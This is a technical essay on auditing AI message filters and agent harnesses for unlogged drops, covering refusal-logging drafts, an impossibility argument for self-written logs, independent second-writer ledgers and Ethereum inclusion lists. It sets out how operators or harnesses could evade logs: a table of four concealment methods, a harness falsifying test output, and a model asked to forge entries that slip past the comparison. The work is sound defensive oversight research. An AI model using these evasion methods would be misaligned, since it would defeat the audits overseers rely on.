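
| Drops the filter logs | Entries in the log | Client checks that succeed | Drop rate calculated from the log |
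|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1,000 | 880 of 880 | 12.0% |
| 90 | 970 | 880 of 880 | 9.3% |
| 0 | 880 | 880 of 880 | 0% |

The log's own proofs succeed in all three cases, just as they did without the display condition. If *Shown*, *Dropped* and *Logged* stand for the sets of items that the filter showed, dropped and logged, the display condition guarantees

*Shown* ⊆ *Logged*

whereas completeness requires

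*Shown* ∪ *Dropped* ⊆ *Logged*.

Better cryptography would not help because, as Zhao argues, nobody can settle a claim from records that would be the same whether it was true or false. The log in the last row, from the day with 120 unlogged drops, would be the same if only 880 items had arrived and the filter had shown them all.

Zhao's remedy is an independent record, such as the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass. The display client is a gateway of this kind for shown items, because nothing should reach the screen without it. Besides checking receipts, it can keep its own list of what it displayed and compare that list with the operator's log in both directions, as Zhao recommends. Suppose the operator brings the log up to 1,000 entries by recording the 30 missing drops as "shown". The basic rule does not catch this, because every item on the screen still has a valid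 entry. But the comparison would find 910 entries marked "shown" and only 880 displays. The operator could avoid this discrepancy by writing no entries for the 30 items.

The rule also does little to prevent delay. If the filter holds a message for three weeks and then shows it with a new log entry, every check succeeds. The log's receipt proves when the log accepted the entry, but the only evidence of when the message arrived is the time the filter reports. Until the filter shows a held message, the user cannot tell it apart from a dropped one.

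### Where the parallel with certificates breaks

Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log their certificates, because browsers reject unlogged ones and an authority gains nothing from a rejected certificate. A filter's operator has the same reason to log every item it wants the user to see. For example, an operator who rewrites a campaign's letter to favour a rival has to log the rewritten text, or the user will never see it. If the user or an auditor later compares the logged text with the original, they will have evidence that the operator can't easily explain away. The display condition is therefore useful against filters that steer users with altered messages, which may be at least as dangerous as filters that hide messages, given how persuasive AI systems have become.

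Refusing to display unlogged content gives the operator no reason to log a letter that the operator wants to disappear. The filter can withhold the letter from the client and write no entry, or it can deliver the letter without a receipt, and the client will block it. The user doesn't see the letter in either case, so the operator can suppress it by not logging it. If the client reports its refusals, a careful operator would withhold the letter, because delivering it would let the user learn that something was blocked.

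An unlogged certificate cannot harm browser users as long as no browser accepts it. A filter, however, can do harm by withholding an item as well as by showing one, and the display condition restricts only what the filter shows. WAICT also focuses on what appears on the screen. Rosenberg can accept that an attacker might leave a site broken for 24 hours, because visitors will see that it is broken. But if a filter withholds a letter from a clinic, the patient has no reason to look for it.

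The difference would remain even if something other than the filter wrote the log entries. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request writes, signs and logs the receipt, so the agent does not control the record of its own actions. The display client could similarly write, sign and log an entry for each item it shows, so that those entries would not depend on the filter's honesty. But dropped items never reach the client, so it can't log them.

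The rule also changes what a user can learn from checking the log. Suppose a software fault causes the filter to miss 3 percent of its log entries at random. On the example day, about 26 of the 880 items chosen for display and about four of the 120 drops would have no entry. Without the rule, a user who looked up 100 items from the screen would probably find about three without entries, and would have good reason to suspect that some drops were unlogged too. With the rule, the client blocks the 26 items, so every item on the screen has an entry. The user's spot check then finds no missing entries, even though the software is as faulty as before and 26 more items are hidden from the user.

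A client that reports refusals, as browsers do with their full-page warnings, gives the user that information back. The 26 refusals reveal the fault, and the user can roughly estimate how many drops are missing from the log by using the refusals' share of the items handed over. This estimate works for accidental faults because they affect shown and dropped items alike. But an operator who deliberately leaves out drops can still log every shown item, leaving the client with no refusals to report. The missing entries are then all for items that the user has never seen and does not know to ask about.

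The client could detect these omissions only if it had information about which items to expect. WAICT's browser can detect a missing proof because the visitor has requested a particular site and the preload list shows that the site must provide one. The display client has no list of the messages that other people sent its user that day. Even if it refused to show any of the day's items until the filter had accounted for all of them, it would need a count from a source other than the filter.

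## Recording every arrival before the filter judges it

One proposal for getting such a count is to require the filter to record each letter's arrival before judging it. If the filter then silently dropped a letter, the log would contain an arrival with no decision, and an auditor could search for such entries.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) gives the clearest version of the idea, setting out what an AI system should record when it declines to generate a text or an image. SCITT is an architecture for append-only logs that issue receipts for signed statements. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no formal standing there, and its version 04 is dated 24 October 2026.

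Kamimura's motivating case is Grok. According to Kamimura, this AI system generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while its provider claimed that its moderation worked. Outsiders could not check whether Grok had refused anything, because refusals usually leave no record they can see. The user of a filter is worse off than the user of an image generator, who at least knows that they made a request.

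*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) makes a related argument about permissions for AI agents. B would log decisions rather than actions, because a decision exists even if nothing follows from it, and a log of actions cannot represent an action that never happened. A filter log already records decisions. Kamimura would start one step earlier, by logging the request that called for a decision.

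### One arrival, one outcome

Under Kamimura's rules, the AI system writes an entry called ATTEMPT when a request comes in, before any safety evaluation begins. The entry contains an identifier, the time, the name of the system, the type of input and a hash of the request, but not the request itself. The system later writes exactly one outcome, which carries the identifier of the ATTEMPT it belongs to. The outcome is DENY if the system refused, GENERATE if it produced the content and ERROR if something broke. The numbers must then satisfy an equation that Kamimura calls the completeness invariant, in which the vertical bars mean "the number of":

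|{ATTEMPT}| = |{DENY}| + |{GENERATE}| + |{ERROR}|

An ATTEMPT without an outcome means the system is still working on the request or failed to log what it did. An outcome without an ATTEMPT suggests the outcome was invented or logging failed. Two outcomes for one ATTEMPT mean the data are corrupt.

Comparing the totals can miss errors that cancel out. If the system wrote two outcomes for one request and none for another, the totals would still match. Kamimura therefore also requires each outcome to refer to exactly one ATTEMPT and forbids two outcomes from sharing an ATTEMPT, so a verifier has to match the entries individually.

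Kamimura did not write the draft for filters, but it is easy to adapt. An arrival takes the place of a request, and the outcomes become the things a filter can do with an item:

arrivals = shown + altered + held + dropped + errors

A message that the filter holds on Monday and shows on Thursday would have two outcomes, which the rule forbids. The simplest solution is to treat a hold as provisional, so that the "held" total includes only items whose latest entry is a hold. Kamimura allows for late outcomes, for example when a person has to review a request, and asks implementers to document how long these outcomes may take. A filter would need a firm deadline, because otherwise its operator could explain every missing outcome by saying that the decision was still pending.

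On the example day, 1,000 items arrive, and the filter logs 880 as shown and 90 as dropped. With nothing altered, held or lost to errors, the right side of the equation comes to 970, which is 30 short of the number of arrivals. The auditor now knows the arrival time and hash of each of the 30 unaccounted-for items. The true drop rate is between 9 percent, if the filter dropped none of the 30, and 12 percent, if it dropped them all.

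With the display condition, we also know that the user saw none of the 30 items, because a display client that requires a logged decision would have refused to show them. If senders may search the log, the clinic can find the arrival entry for its letter and learn that the letter reached the filter.

Arrival entries also help against delay, which the display condition does little to prevent. If the log issues a receipt on 3 March for a message's arrival entry, the message must have arrived by then.

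An arrival entry's usefulness depends on what it records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a log covers an action and whether it keeps enough detail to reconstruct what happened. A log might record that an agent queried a database but leave out the query and the answer. Similarly, if a filter gave each arrival only a running number, the auditor would know that 30 outcomes were missing but not which letters they belonged to.

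Somebody also has to define what counts as an arrival. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that established logging standards can protect entries or reveal missing messages between machines, but do not specify which events must produce an entry. Many operators would probably run a spam rule before the AI to save money. If the program that records arrivals ran after the spam rule, the equation would leave out everything the rule had deleted. Kamimura requires the entry to come before *any* safety evaluation, which would put the recording program ahead of the spam rule.

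### Ways for the equation to hold when letters are missing

If the filter skips the arrival entry as well as the outcome, the log for the example day contains 970 arrivals and 970 outcomes, so the equation still holds. Kamimura acknowledges that the mechanism cannot detect an ATTEMPT that the system never logged.

Outsiders also cannot check whether the arrival entry came first. The filter could read a letter and decide to drop it before choosing whether to record its arrival. It might not need to read the letter, because the sender's address is enough to identify a campaign's mail. Kamimura mentions hardware that attests which program a machine is running, but adds that this alone would not establish that the system had logged every request.

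An operator could also delete an arrival together with its outcome. The equation would still hold, with 999 on each side instead of 1,000. Kamimura notes that detecting such a deletion requires a prior commitment to the whole set of entries. A witnessed log provides one, because its signed summary includes the number of entries. *CPP Core*, a sister draft (Kamimura, 2026), therefore requires verifiers to compare the size of the tree with a sealed event count.

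The commitment protects only entries that have already reached the log. In Kamimura's lightest suggested deployment, the system keeps its entries locally and registers them once a day, which would give a filter's operator up to a day to remove awkward pairs. The strictest registers each entry within seconds. The safest order for a filter would be to get the log's receipt for an item's arrival before judging the item.

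The outcome itself can also be false. An operator who does not want to log a drop could log an error instead. Thirty errors in 1,000 items might look odd, but software does break. The following table compares four ways of concealing the 30 drops:

| What the operator does about the 30 drops | Arrivals in the log | Outcomes in the log | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the arrivals but no outcomes | 1,000 | 970 | 30 open entries |
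| Records neither | 970 | 970 | Nothing in the log |
| Records both, then deletes both after witnesses have signed | 970 | 970 | The signed summary, which counts 2,000 entries instead of 1,940 |
| Records both, but calls the drops errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | Perhaps the number of errors |

Checking the equation requires the complete log, because search results can be incomplete. *Notarized Agents* gives the example of a log operator who returns ten receipts when twenty exist. Each of the ten has a valid proof, and nothing indicates that the other ten are missing. One remedy is to download the whole log and search it locally. That should be manageable for a single user, whose filter would write about 2,000 entries on a day with 1,000 arrivals.

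Arrival entries are most useful against accidents. If the filter crashes while judging a letter, or a later routine discards the letter because of bad formatting, the open entry remains. This works only if the same fault does not also stop the code that records arrivals. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that detected every kind of tampering in its developers' tests. But in an earlier build, its records of network calls, file events and human approvals were empty in every real capture. The developers had installed the code that intercepts these events but had not connected it to the recorder in the process they were observing, so the software discarded every event without an error message. A filter log with that fault would contain no arrivals and no outcomes, so the equation would still balance, with zero on both sides.

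Kamimura has become more cautious about what the equation achieves. In the first version of the draft, Kamimura called the evidence of a refusal a "Negative Proof", then renamed it a "Verifiable Refusal Record" in the next. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026), a related draft from February, still described the same pattern as "guaranteeing no selective logging". In version 03, from August, Kamimura wrote that creating the ATTEMPT early "prevents selective logging". Kamimura dropped "prevents" in version 04, which accurately claims only that selective logging becomes detectable among the ATTEMPTs that the system registered.

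Nobody outside Kamimura's organisation is known to have implemented the format. The organisation has published a proof of concept for a companion specification, but has not assessed it against the draft. The proposal is well defined but has no record of use, even for the refusals it was meant for.

### Why a filter cannot certify its own log

A cleverer log format would not close the remaining gap, because Zhao's result about seals also applies to any records that the audited party writes alone.

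In the proof's model, the audited party, here the filter and whoever runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out things it did, but it never records things it didn't do. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway controlled by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge that record. A *world* is one complete history of a period, including the records, that fits these assumptions.

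An auditor applies a rule to the records and reaches one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Zhao's lemma is that if two worlds give the auditor the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

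Suppose the claim is that the filter log has an entry for every item that arrived on Tuesday, and the auditor has only the filter's own log. The proof for one silent drop then goes like this:

1. In one world, 970 items arrive, and the filter records the arrival and outcome of each. The claim is true.
2. In the other world, the same 970 items arrive, and so does the clinic's letter. The filter drops the letter and records neither its arrival nor the drop. The claim is false.
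3. The log is the same in both worlds. It has the same entries, the same root hash and the same signatures, and honest witnesses sign the same summary.
4. The rule reads the same log and must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with the letter, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it. Only "undecidable" is left.

The same argument works for numbers other than 970. For any day on which the filter logged everything, there is a possible day with the same log and one more item that the filter dropped without logging. So a sound rule that uses only the filter's records can never certify that they are complete, even when they are. This matters as much to honest operators as to auditors, because honest operators cannot prove their honesty from their own logs.

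The impossibility does not depend on the model's generous assumptions. If the filter could also invent entries, or if the independent writer sometimes made mistakes, there would be more possible worlds, and the two in the proof would still be among them. The remedy, however, depends on the independent writer being accurate. If an accurate mail gateway records 971 letters, the auditor can tell the two worlds apart. But if the gateway sometimes loses entries, or if letters can reach the filter without passing through it, a count of 970 is also compatible with 971 arrivals, and the auditor's verdict is again "undecidable".

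A log is much easier to prove incomplete than complete, because one letter that demonstrably reached the filter and has no entry is enough. The outside record must still identify the event precisely. In a teaching example of Zhao's, a mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three. Zhao leaves open who sent the fourth, since the agent may have sent it without logging it, or a person may have used the account. A filter raises the same difficulty if the mail server shows that a letter reached a mailbox the user also opens on a phone, because the user may have deleted the letter on the phone before the filter fetched it.

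The operator's own filter log can provide evidence against the operator, as the 30 open entries on the example day do, but it cannot show that nothing else is missing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes grading AI audits by how independent they are, calls an audit based on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence", which is a little too strong for a filter log.

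The proof also concerns certainty, and Zhao does not consider sampling. If an auditor sends the filter known messages and finds all of them in the log, the auditor has some reason to think that large omissions are unlikely. Zhao constructed the email example for teaching and did not test the method in practice, but there is experimental evidence from AI agents.

### Comparing the log with a second writer's

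A second writer is a party outside the filter's control that keeps its own record of the same events. It could be a small separate program that receives every item first, records the item's hash and the time, and then passes the item to the filter. On the example day, its list would contain 1,000 hashes. If the filter had recorded neither arrival nor outcome for 30 items, comparing that list with the filter's log would show which 30 were missing.

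Dai and colleagues found nothing like this in the source code of 16 AI agent frameworks. They examined the code using a language model that had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. No framework kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had append-only logs written by that same software. A repeat audit using a model from a different company also found no such record.

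They also tested whether people could detect alterations without a second record. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 agent records. Twenty volunteers read the altered records and the originals, with three people judging each copy. By majority vote, the volunteers judged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals to be altered.

The researchers then built a second writer. Whatever a harness does, it must exchange messages with the AI model, and it must act on the computer by starting programs and changing files. A separate process recorded what happened at these two points in a ledger that the harness could not write to. In the strictest test, the network settings also left the harness no way to reach the model except through the recording process. The comparison works in both directions:

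1. A fixed rule for each record format splits the harness's record into units, such as one piece of text from the model or the output of one tool.
2. For each unit in the ledger, a program looks for a match in the harness's record. If there is none, the harness left something out.
3. For each unit in the harness's record, the program looks for a match in the ledger. If there is none, the harness invented or changed something.
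4. The program ignores a short list of units that harnesses legitimately write themselves. The structure of the record determines what is on this list, and the wording of a unit plays no part.

The strictest test covered 84 runs of three harnesses. Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before the first run, then copied 66 of the records and altered one unit in each copy. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 changes and all 19 inventions. The search for invented or changed material flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had left out tool calls. To check that the search for inventions was not simply too lax, the researchers also compared unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the search flagged all 199.

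The researchers had to refine the comparison to eliminate false alarms. In an earlier test on 115 unaltered records, it flagged 37 when it used only the exceptions they had named in advance. After they read the records and added more exceptions, it flagged one. Most of the false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the part of the ledger that records the model's messages has no copy of it.

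The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add inventions that the comparison would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text. In 35 others, it reused a genuine sentence from the same record, and the comparison missed every one because it checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, not how often. A stricter version, in which each ledger entry could account for only one unit, caught all 50 attempts in the second of two rounds. However, it also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records in one format, where the original had raised none.

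### What carries over from agents to filters

Like a harness between a model and a computer, a filter between senders and its user has two points that an outsider can monitor, one where items arrive and one where the display client receives them. The outsider can check every "shown" entry in the log against the client's list of what it showed. A record of arrivals kept independently of the filter would allow the same kind of check on the log's account of what came in.

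Comparing the filter log with the second writer's record would reveal both letters that the filter left out of its log and logged letters that never existed. Suppose the filter drops 30 letters from one party's campaign and logs them correctly, but its operator adds 30 invented letters from the rival campaign to the log and marks them as dropped. An auditor who looked only at the log would see the two campaigns treated equally, and the equation would hold. The invented letters would be missing from the second writer's record.

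The reuse trick has an equivalent in ordinary mail. If a shop sends the same message twice, both copies may have the same hash. A filter that logged one copy and silently dropped the other would pass a check that only looked for the hash in the log. Each arrival therefore needs its own identifier, and each log entry must account for only one arrival, as Kamimura requires for outcomes.

These detection rates do not apply to a filter's log, because Dai and colleagues compared pieces of text, whereas a filter's auditor would mostly compare hashes. Comparing hashes is simpler but less tolerant of small differences. In one of their tests, the comparison missed four changes because the ledger kept line endings that the harness's record had removed. With hashes, a single different line ending makes two copies of a letter look like two different letters, so the second writer and the filter would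 have to hash exactly the same bytes. Recording should still take little time and storage. The recording process typically delayed each exchange with the model by about a millisecond, and a common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for 1,000 arrivals would need about 32 kilobytes.

The second writer also has to receive information before anything can falsify it. In one experiment, researchers made a harness replace the output of a failed software test with a passing result before the model or the record received it. The half of the ledger that recorded the model's messages therefore contained the false result. Only the other half, which recorded how the test program actually ended, revealed the substitution, and it did so in all 11 runs where the harness had made one. Similarly, if a filter collected the mail itself and then reported the arrivals to an outside recorder, the recorder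 would write down whatever the filter reported.

Dai and colleagues treated the harness as the adversary and assumed that whoever ran the recording process was honest. With a filter, the operator is the main suspect, so a second recording process on the operator's servers would add little. For agents, the researchers could partly check the ledger against copies of the exchanges kept by the company that supplied the model. All 708 copies from the strictest test matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the company returned copies of only about three quarters of the exchanges, but those also matched.

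A second writer also does not correct the filter's judgement. If the filter logs the clinic's letter as "dropped: suspected fraud", every comparison succeeds, but the patient still misses the appointment unless someone reads the entry in time and objects.

Zhao recommends that each organisation using AI agents name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare its record with the agent's. A filter that handles email, chat and news feeds would need a second writer for each channel. For email, the sender and the services that carry the message all handle it before the filter does, and any of them could keep a record. In a chat app whose maker also runs the filter, perhaps only the sender could.

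## Giving senders and carriers evidence of what was dropped

When a filter silently drops a clinic's letter, the clinic and the mail service that carried it both know the letter was sent, but neither can prove much. The clinic could have written its copy afterwards, and the patient never sees the mail service's records. Several mechanisms could turn what the clinic and the mail service know into evidence. They range from numbering messages, so that a reader can notice a gap, to blocking everything else the filter delivers until it has accounted for every missing item.

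### Numbered streams

If a newsletter numbers its issues, a reader who receives issue 43 right after issue 41 knows that issue 42 existed. A display client could check for such gaps automatically, as long as each sender numbers its messages separately for each recipient. If a clinic used one series for all its patients, each patient would see gaps even when the filter had dropped nothing. The sender also has to sign the number together with the text, or the filter could relabel issue 43 as 42 to hide the gap.

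The gap appears only if a later issue gets through. If the filter drops everything after issue 41, the newsletter seems to have stopped, much as a log with its last entries cut off still looks complete. The sender could announce the latest issue number every Monday, and a client set up to check for the announcement would detect that it was missing. But if the filter has blocked a sender from the first day, the client has no record of the newsletter and won't check for missing issues or announcements. Numbering is therefore better at revealing accidents and single suppressed messages than a filter that blocks a sender completely.

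A gap in the numbering also doesn't show what caused it. The sender may have skipped a number, or the message may have been lost before it reached the filter.

The client could also enforce the numbering by refusing to display issue 43 until the filter logs an outcome for issue 42. An operator who wants the user to keep reading the newsletter would then have to admit to dropping issue 42. This would not deter an operator who wants to silence the newsletter, because the client would block the later issues for them.

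### Arrival receipts

An arrival receipt gives evidence to the sender instead of the reader. Suppose the filter has an intake, a small program that accepts items for the user. When the clinic's letter comes in, the intake signs a statement containing the letter's hash, an identifier, the time and a promise to log an outcome within 24 hours, and the clinic keeps it. A certificate log's receipt is similarly a promise to add an entry by a deadline.

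After 24 hours, the clinic can demand the outcome. An honest operator answers with the log entry and its inclusion proof, whether the filter showed the letter or dropped it. If the log has no entry, the clinic holds a signed promise that the operator broke. Someone can show that the entry is missing by searching the whole log, or the operator can keep the outcomes in the kind of tree that WAICT uses to prove that a site is absent.

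On the example day, the intake would issue 1,000 receipts, and the senders of the 30 unlogged items would hold receipts with no outcome, which only one of them has to check. If 30 different senders each had an independent 5 percent chance of checking, the chance that at least one would check is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. If the clinic's letter were the only silent drop, the chance would be 5 percent. If all 30 items came from one campaign, detection would depend on whether that campaign checks its receipts.

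### When the intake refuses to sign

An operator can avoid creating this evidence by issuing no receipt for a letter it may want to drop. The clinic would notice the missing receipt and could call the patient. But it couldn't prove to anyone else that the letter had reached the intake, because a clinic that never sent a letter would have no receipt either.

If the clinic insists on getting a signed receipt before sending the letter, a dishonest sender could collect the receipt, send nothing and accuse the filter of hiding a letter. If the clinic sends the letter first, the intake can read it and then decline to sign the receipt.

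Adding more messages to the exchange does not solve the problem. The intake wants the letter and the clinic wants the receipt, but each message travels in one direction, so it can complete only one side's half of the exchange. One side must therefore get everything it wants first, and it can stop while the other is still waiting. Cryptographers call this the problem of fair exchange, and they usually solve it with a third party that both sides trust.

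The third party does not have to handle every letter. It can step in only when the direct exchange fails:

1. The clinic sends the letter to the intake and waits an hour for a receipt.
2. If none comes, the clinic deposits the letter with the third party, which records its hash and the time.
3. The third party keeps the letter in a box that the intake has agreed to empty regularly, and gives the clinic a receipt of its own.
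4. Under the rules of the system, the deposit counts as an arrival, whether or not the intake collects the letter.

The operator then gains nothing by refusing to sign. The third party is now a second writer for the disputed letters, and it must keep the box available because otherwise the operator could plausibly say that the intake could not collect them.

### What email senders learn

Email systems have dealt with this problem for decades. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) defines the protocol mail servers use to pass messages to one another. The sending server connects to the receiving server, names the sender and recipient, transmits the message and waits for a numerical reply code. A reply of 250 means the receiving server accepts the message, and 550 is a common code for refusing it.

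A server takes on a duty when it accepts a message. *Re: Spam filtering bcps* (2006), a message on the North American Network Operators Group mailing list, quotes the previous edition of the standard, which made a server responsible for "either delivering a message or properly reporting the failure to do so". A server can dispose of a message by refusing it during the connection, accepting it and sending a failure notice later (a bounce), or accepting it and sending no notice.

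Refusal during the connection works well for honest senders. The clinic's server still has the letter and can identify its writer, so it can report the refusal to that person. The answer goes back over the open connection, so a forged sender address cannot misdirect it. Under Klensin's standard, a sending server should wait ten minutes for the final answer, and an AI model can read most letters well within that time. However, the basic protocol allows only one answer for the whole message. If a letter has two recipients on the same server and only one recipient's filter accepts it, the server cannot accept it for one and refuse it for the other at that stage.

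A bounce goes to the return address in the message, and anyone can forge that address. Spammers used strangers' addresses, so servers that bounced spam sent failure notices to people who had not sent it. *Re: RFC 5321, 5322* (Sherman, 2008), a message on the Exim mail server's mailing list, quotes part of a discussion of the email standard. According to a summary quoted there, a server should send a bounce only if it knows that the notice will be "usefully delivered", and an operator that bounces spam or viruses will become "an Internet pariah".

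The same summary describes silent dropping as strongly discouraged but not prohibited. One participant asked how a server could tell that a bounce would be useful, and whether the caution about bounces conflicted with the advice against silent dropping. They conflict once a server has accepted a message and cannot verify its sender, because it must then risk either bothering a stranger with a bounce or leaving a genuine sender uninformed. The server can avoid this choice by refusing the message before accepting it.

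A personal AI filter that reads a mailbox would usually act too late for that, because the mail provider has already accepted the message. It could still send a failure notice when the provider has verified that the message came from the domain it names. The clinic would then learn that the filter had dropped its letter, and most forged messages would produce no notice.

Even when a receiving server behaves well, the sender gets information but no proof. The server does not sign its answer, so the clinic has only its own record that the answer was 250. Operators have also disagreed about what counts as delivery. In 2006 some argued that a message had been delivered even if the receiving site's policy was to send it straight to the trash. On that reading, a server could meet its duty while the recipient saw nothing. Servers have long had a duty to account for messages, but the protocol has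 no automatic way to enforce it and does not penalise a server that drops mail silently. The standard's draft successor, IETF's *SMTP* (2025), clarifies the existing rules without adding or changing functions.

### Inclusion lists in Ethereum

The developers of Ethereum designed a rule that does penalise omissions. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of payments and other transactions, divided into blocks. Validators, participants who have put down a deposit, propose new blocks and vote on them. A few specialised companies, called builders, now assemble most blocks, so they can leave out a valid transaction without making the block invalid. According to *Hegotá*, a page on Ethereum's website, the affected user can only wait and hope.

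The proposed remedy is called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL). Its designers first published the idea in *Fork-Choice enforced Inclusion Lists (FOCIL)* (2024), after a week-long meeting in Berlin. The specification by Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7805*, divides the work as follows. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds:

1. The protocol selects 16 validators to make lists. During the first 8 seconds, each of them signs and broadcasts a list of up to 8 kibibytes (8,192 bytes) of transactions that it has seen waiting in the public pool.
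2. The other validators store the lists that reach them. After 9 seconds, they stop adding new ones.
3. The builder can collect lists until second 11, and then adds their transactions to the next block.
4. Once the block is out, the voting validators compare it with the lists they stored. They vote for it only if it contains every listed transaction or has a valid reason for leaving one out.

The block may leave out the transaction only if there is too little room left or the transaction is invalid, for example because the account no longer has enough money. Validators can check both conditions themselves. If neither applies, they withhold their votes even though the block breaks no other rule, and without their votes it cannot become part of the chain.

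A browser judges a certificate by the receipts that come with it. Under FOCIL, validators would also judge a block by what is missing from it, using lists from someone other than the builder. One honest list-maker among the 16 would be enough for them to notice a missing transaction, provided its list included the transaction and reached the other validators in time. If a list-maker sent two different lists, validators would ignore both. Thiery and colleagues include no payment for list-makers and rely on some of them to do the job out of public spirit.

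FOCIL has never run on Ethereum's live network. Ethereum's *focil-devnet-0 spec* scheduled the first dedicated test network for 31 August 2026. The tests were to include a builder that deliberately left out transactions, but there were no purpose-built tools for that part yet. A week later, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) gave FOCIL its highest priority rating for the Hegotá upgrade, which meant that developers would sooner delay the upgrade than remove FOCIL. All seven graders had given it the top mark.

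FOCIL's supporters withdrew it from Hegotá anyway on 3 December. Julian Ma, one of its designers, said in The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026) that the aim was to free capacity for defending against codebreaking by quantum computers and AI. Developers had discussed dropping FOCIL for the same reason in late November but reached no decision, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-generated summary of another outlet's report, adds that all six teams that write one of the two main kinds of Ethereum software supported the removal. One developer called the feature too complex and another called it unready. Formal approval of the removal was due the following week. Nobody has shown that the rule works against a dishonest builder, though the withdrawal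 does not show that it would fail.

### A display condition for whole batches

A display client could apply the same principle to a filter. No published design seems to do so, and the version described here is an untested extrapolation from Ethereum's proposal. It relies on carriers, the services that bring items to the filter, such as a mail provider, a chat service or a news publisher's server. The roles correspond roughly like this:

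| Role | Ethereum with FOCIL | Personal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Decides what goes in | Builder | Filter |
| Lists what is waiting | 16 validators | Carriers |
| Refuses incomplete work | Voting validators | Display client |
| What it refuses | A block | A batch of items |
| What a listed item must get | A place in the block, or a valid reason for its absence | A logged outcome |

The client works in batches of, for example, one hour:

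1. Each carrier records an identifier and a hash for every item it hands to the filter.
2. At the end of the hour, the carrier signs its list and sends it directly to the display client, bypassing the filter. A carrier with nothing to report signs an empty list, so that the client can tell a quiet hour from a missing list.
3. The filter delivers the items it wants to show, together with one logged outcome and inclusion proof for every item that arrived.
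4. The client matches each listed item to exactly one outcome. If every item has one, the client shows the batch. If any outcome is missing, it shows nothing from the batch and asks the filter for the missing entries.

The filter may still drop items, or hold them if the log gives a deadline for each hold. The client requires only that the filter log what it did. Ethereum's rule is stronger, because a builder must include a listed transaction unless validators can verify a reason to leave it out. The client cannot verify a reason such as "suspected fraud", so it has to accept any drop that the filter logs.

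If *Listed* is the set of items on the carriers' lists, the client now guarantees for every batch it displays that

*Shown* ∪ *Listed* ⊆ *Logged*.

This amounts to completeness whenever the carriers list every item that the filter drops, or *Dropped* ⊆ *Listed*.

On the example day, treated as a single batch, the carriers list 1,000 items. The filter delivers 880 items and 970 outcomes. Under the simpler display condition, the client would show all 880 items. With the carriers' list, it shows nothing, because 30 listed items have no outcomes. The operator must log those 30 drops before the client will display anything, and the auditor then gets the true drop rate of 12 percent.

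Even if the client refused nothing, it could use the lists to show the 880 items with a warning that the filter had not accounted for 30 others. But this would depend on users reading the warning and acting on it, which the designers of certificate logging did not expect of people browsing the web. Refusal puts pressure on the operator even if the user ignores every warning.

Blocking a whole batch over one missing outcome also penalizes honest mistakes. If a filter accidentally fails to log one item in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one unlogged item. With hourly batches of about 42 items, the chance is about 4 percent, so the client would block roughly one batch a day. That is tolerable if the client names the missing items and an honest operator can add their outcomes within seconds. If repairs took a day, the clinic's letter might arrive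 too late because the filter had failed to log someone else's newsletter. Smaller batches limit this harm, but they also reduce the penalty for a dishonest operator who omits an outcome.

### Carriers that help the filter

The batch rule fails for any item that the carrier agrees to leave off its list. Suppose 600 of the day's items come by email, 300 by chat and 100 from news publishers. If the chat service's owner also runs the filter, the owner can drop a chat message and omit it from both the chat list and the filter's log. The chat list is then written by the party it is supposed to check, and Zhao's proof applies to it. The batch rule still protects the 700 items from other carriers.

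Ethereum needs only one honest list-maker because all 16 can see the same public pool. Carriers normally see only their own traffic, so the user needs each of them to be honest. Email could have some overlap, since the sender's mail service and the recipient's provider both handle a letter. If both sent lists to the client, the operator would need help from both to hide the letter.

If a carrier sends two different lists, the client should require an outcome for every item on either list. If the client ignored the carrier instead, as Ethereum's rule would have it do, a carrier that wanted to help the filter could send two lists on purpose, and the filter would not have to account for any of that carrier's items. The carrier's signatures on the two lists would also prove that it had broken the rules.

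A hostile carrier could also list letters that never existed. The filter could not accurately log outcomes for them, so the client would block real mail. The carrier should therefore have to hand over, on request, an item that matches each hash on its list. If it can't, the client can ignore that entry. This means the carrier has to store each item until the client has accepted the batch.

### Junk, fetched pages and anonymous mail

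Junk messages can make the lists too long. A million of them would add 32 megabytes of hashes to the carriers' lists, and the filter would have to log a million outcomes. Thiery and colleagues limit the size of each list for a similar reason, but with a filter, a limit makes it possible to hide letters. A list of 8 kibibytes has room for only 256 hashes of 32 bytes, even without identifiers. If a mail provider filled its list in order of arrival, an operator's ally could send 256 junk messages at the start of the hour, leaving no room for a campaign's letter that came later.

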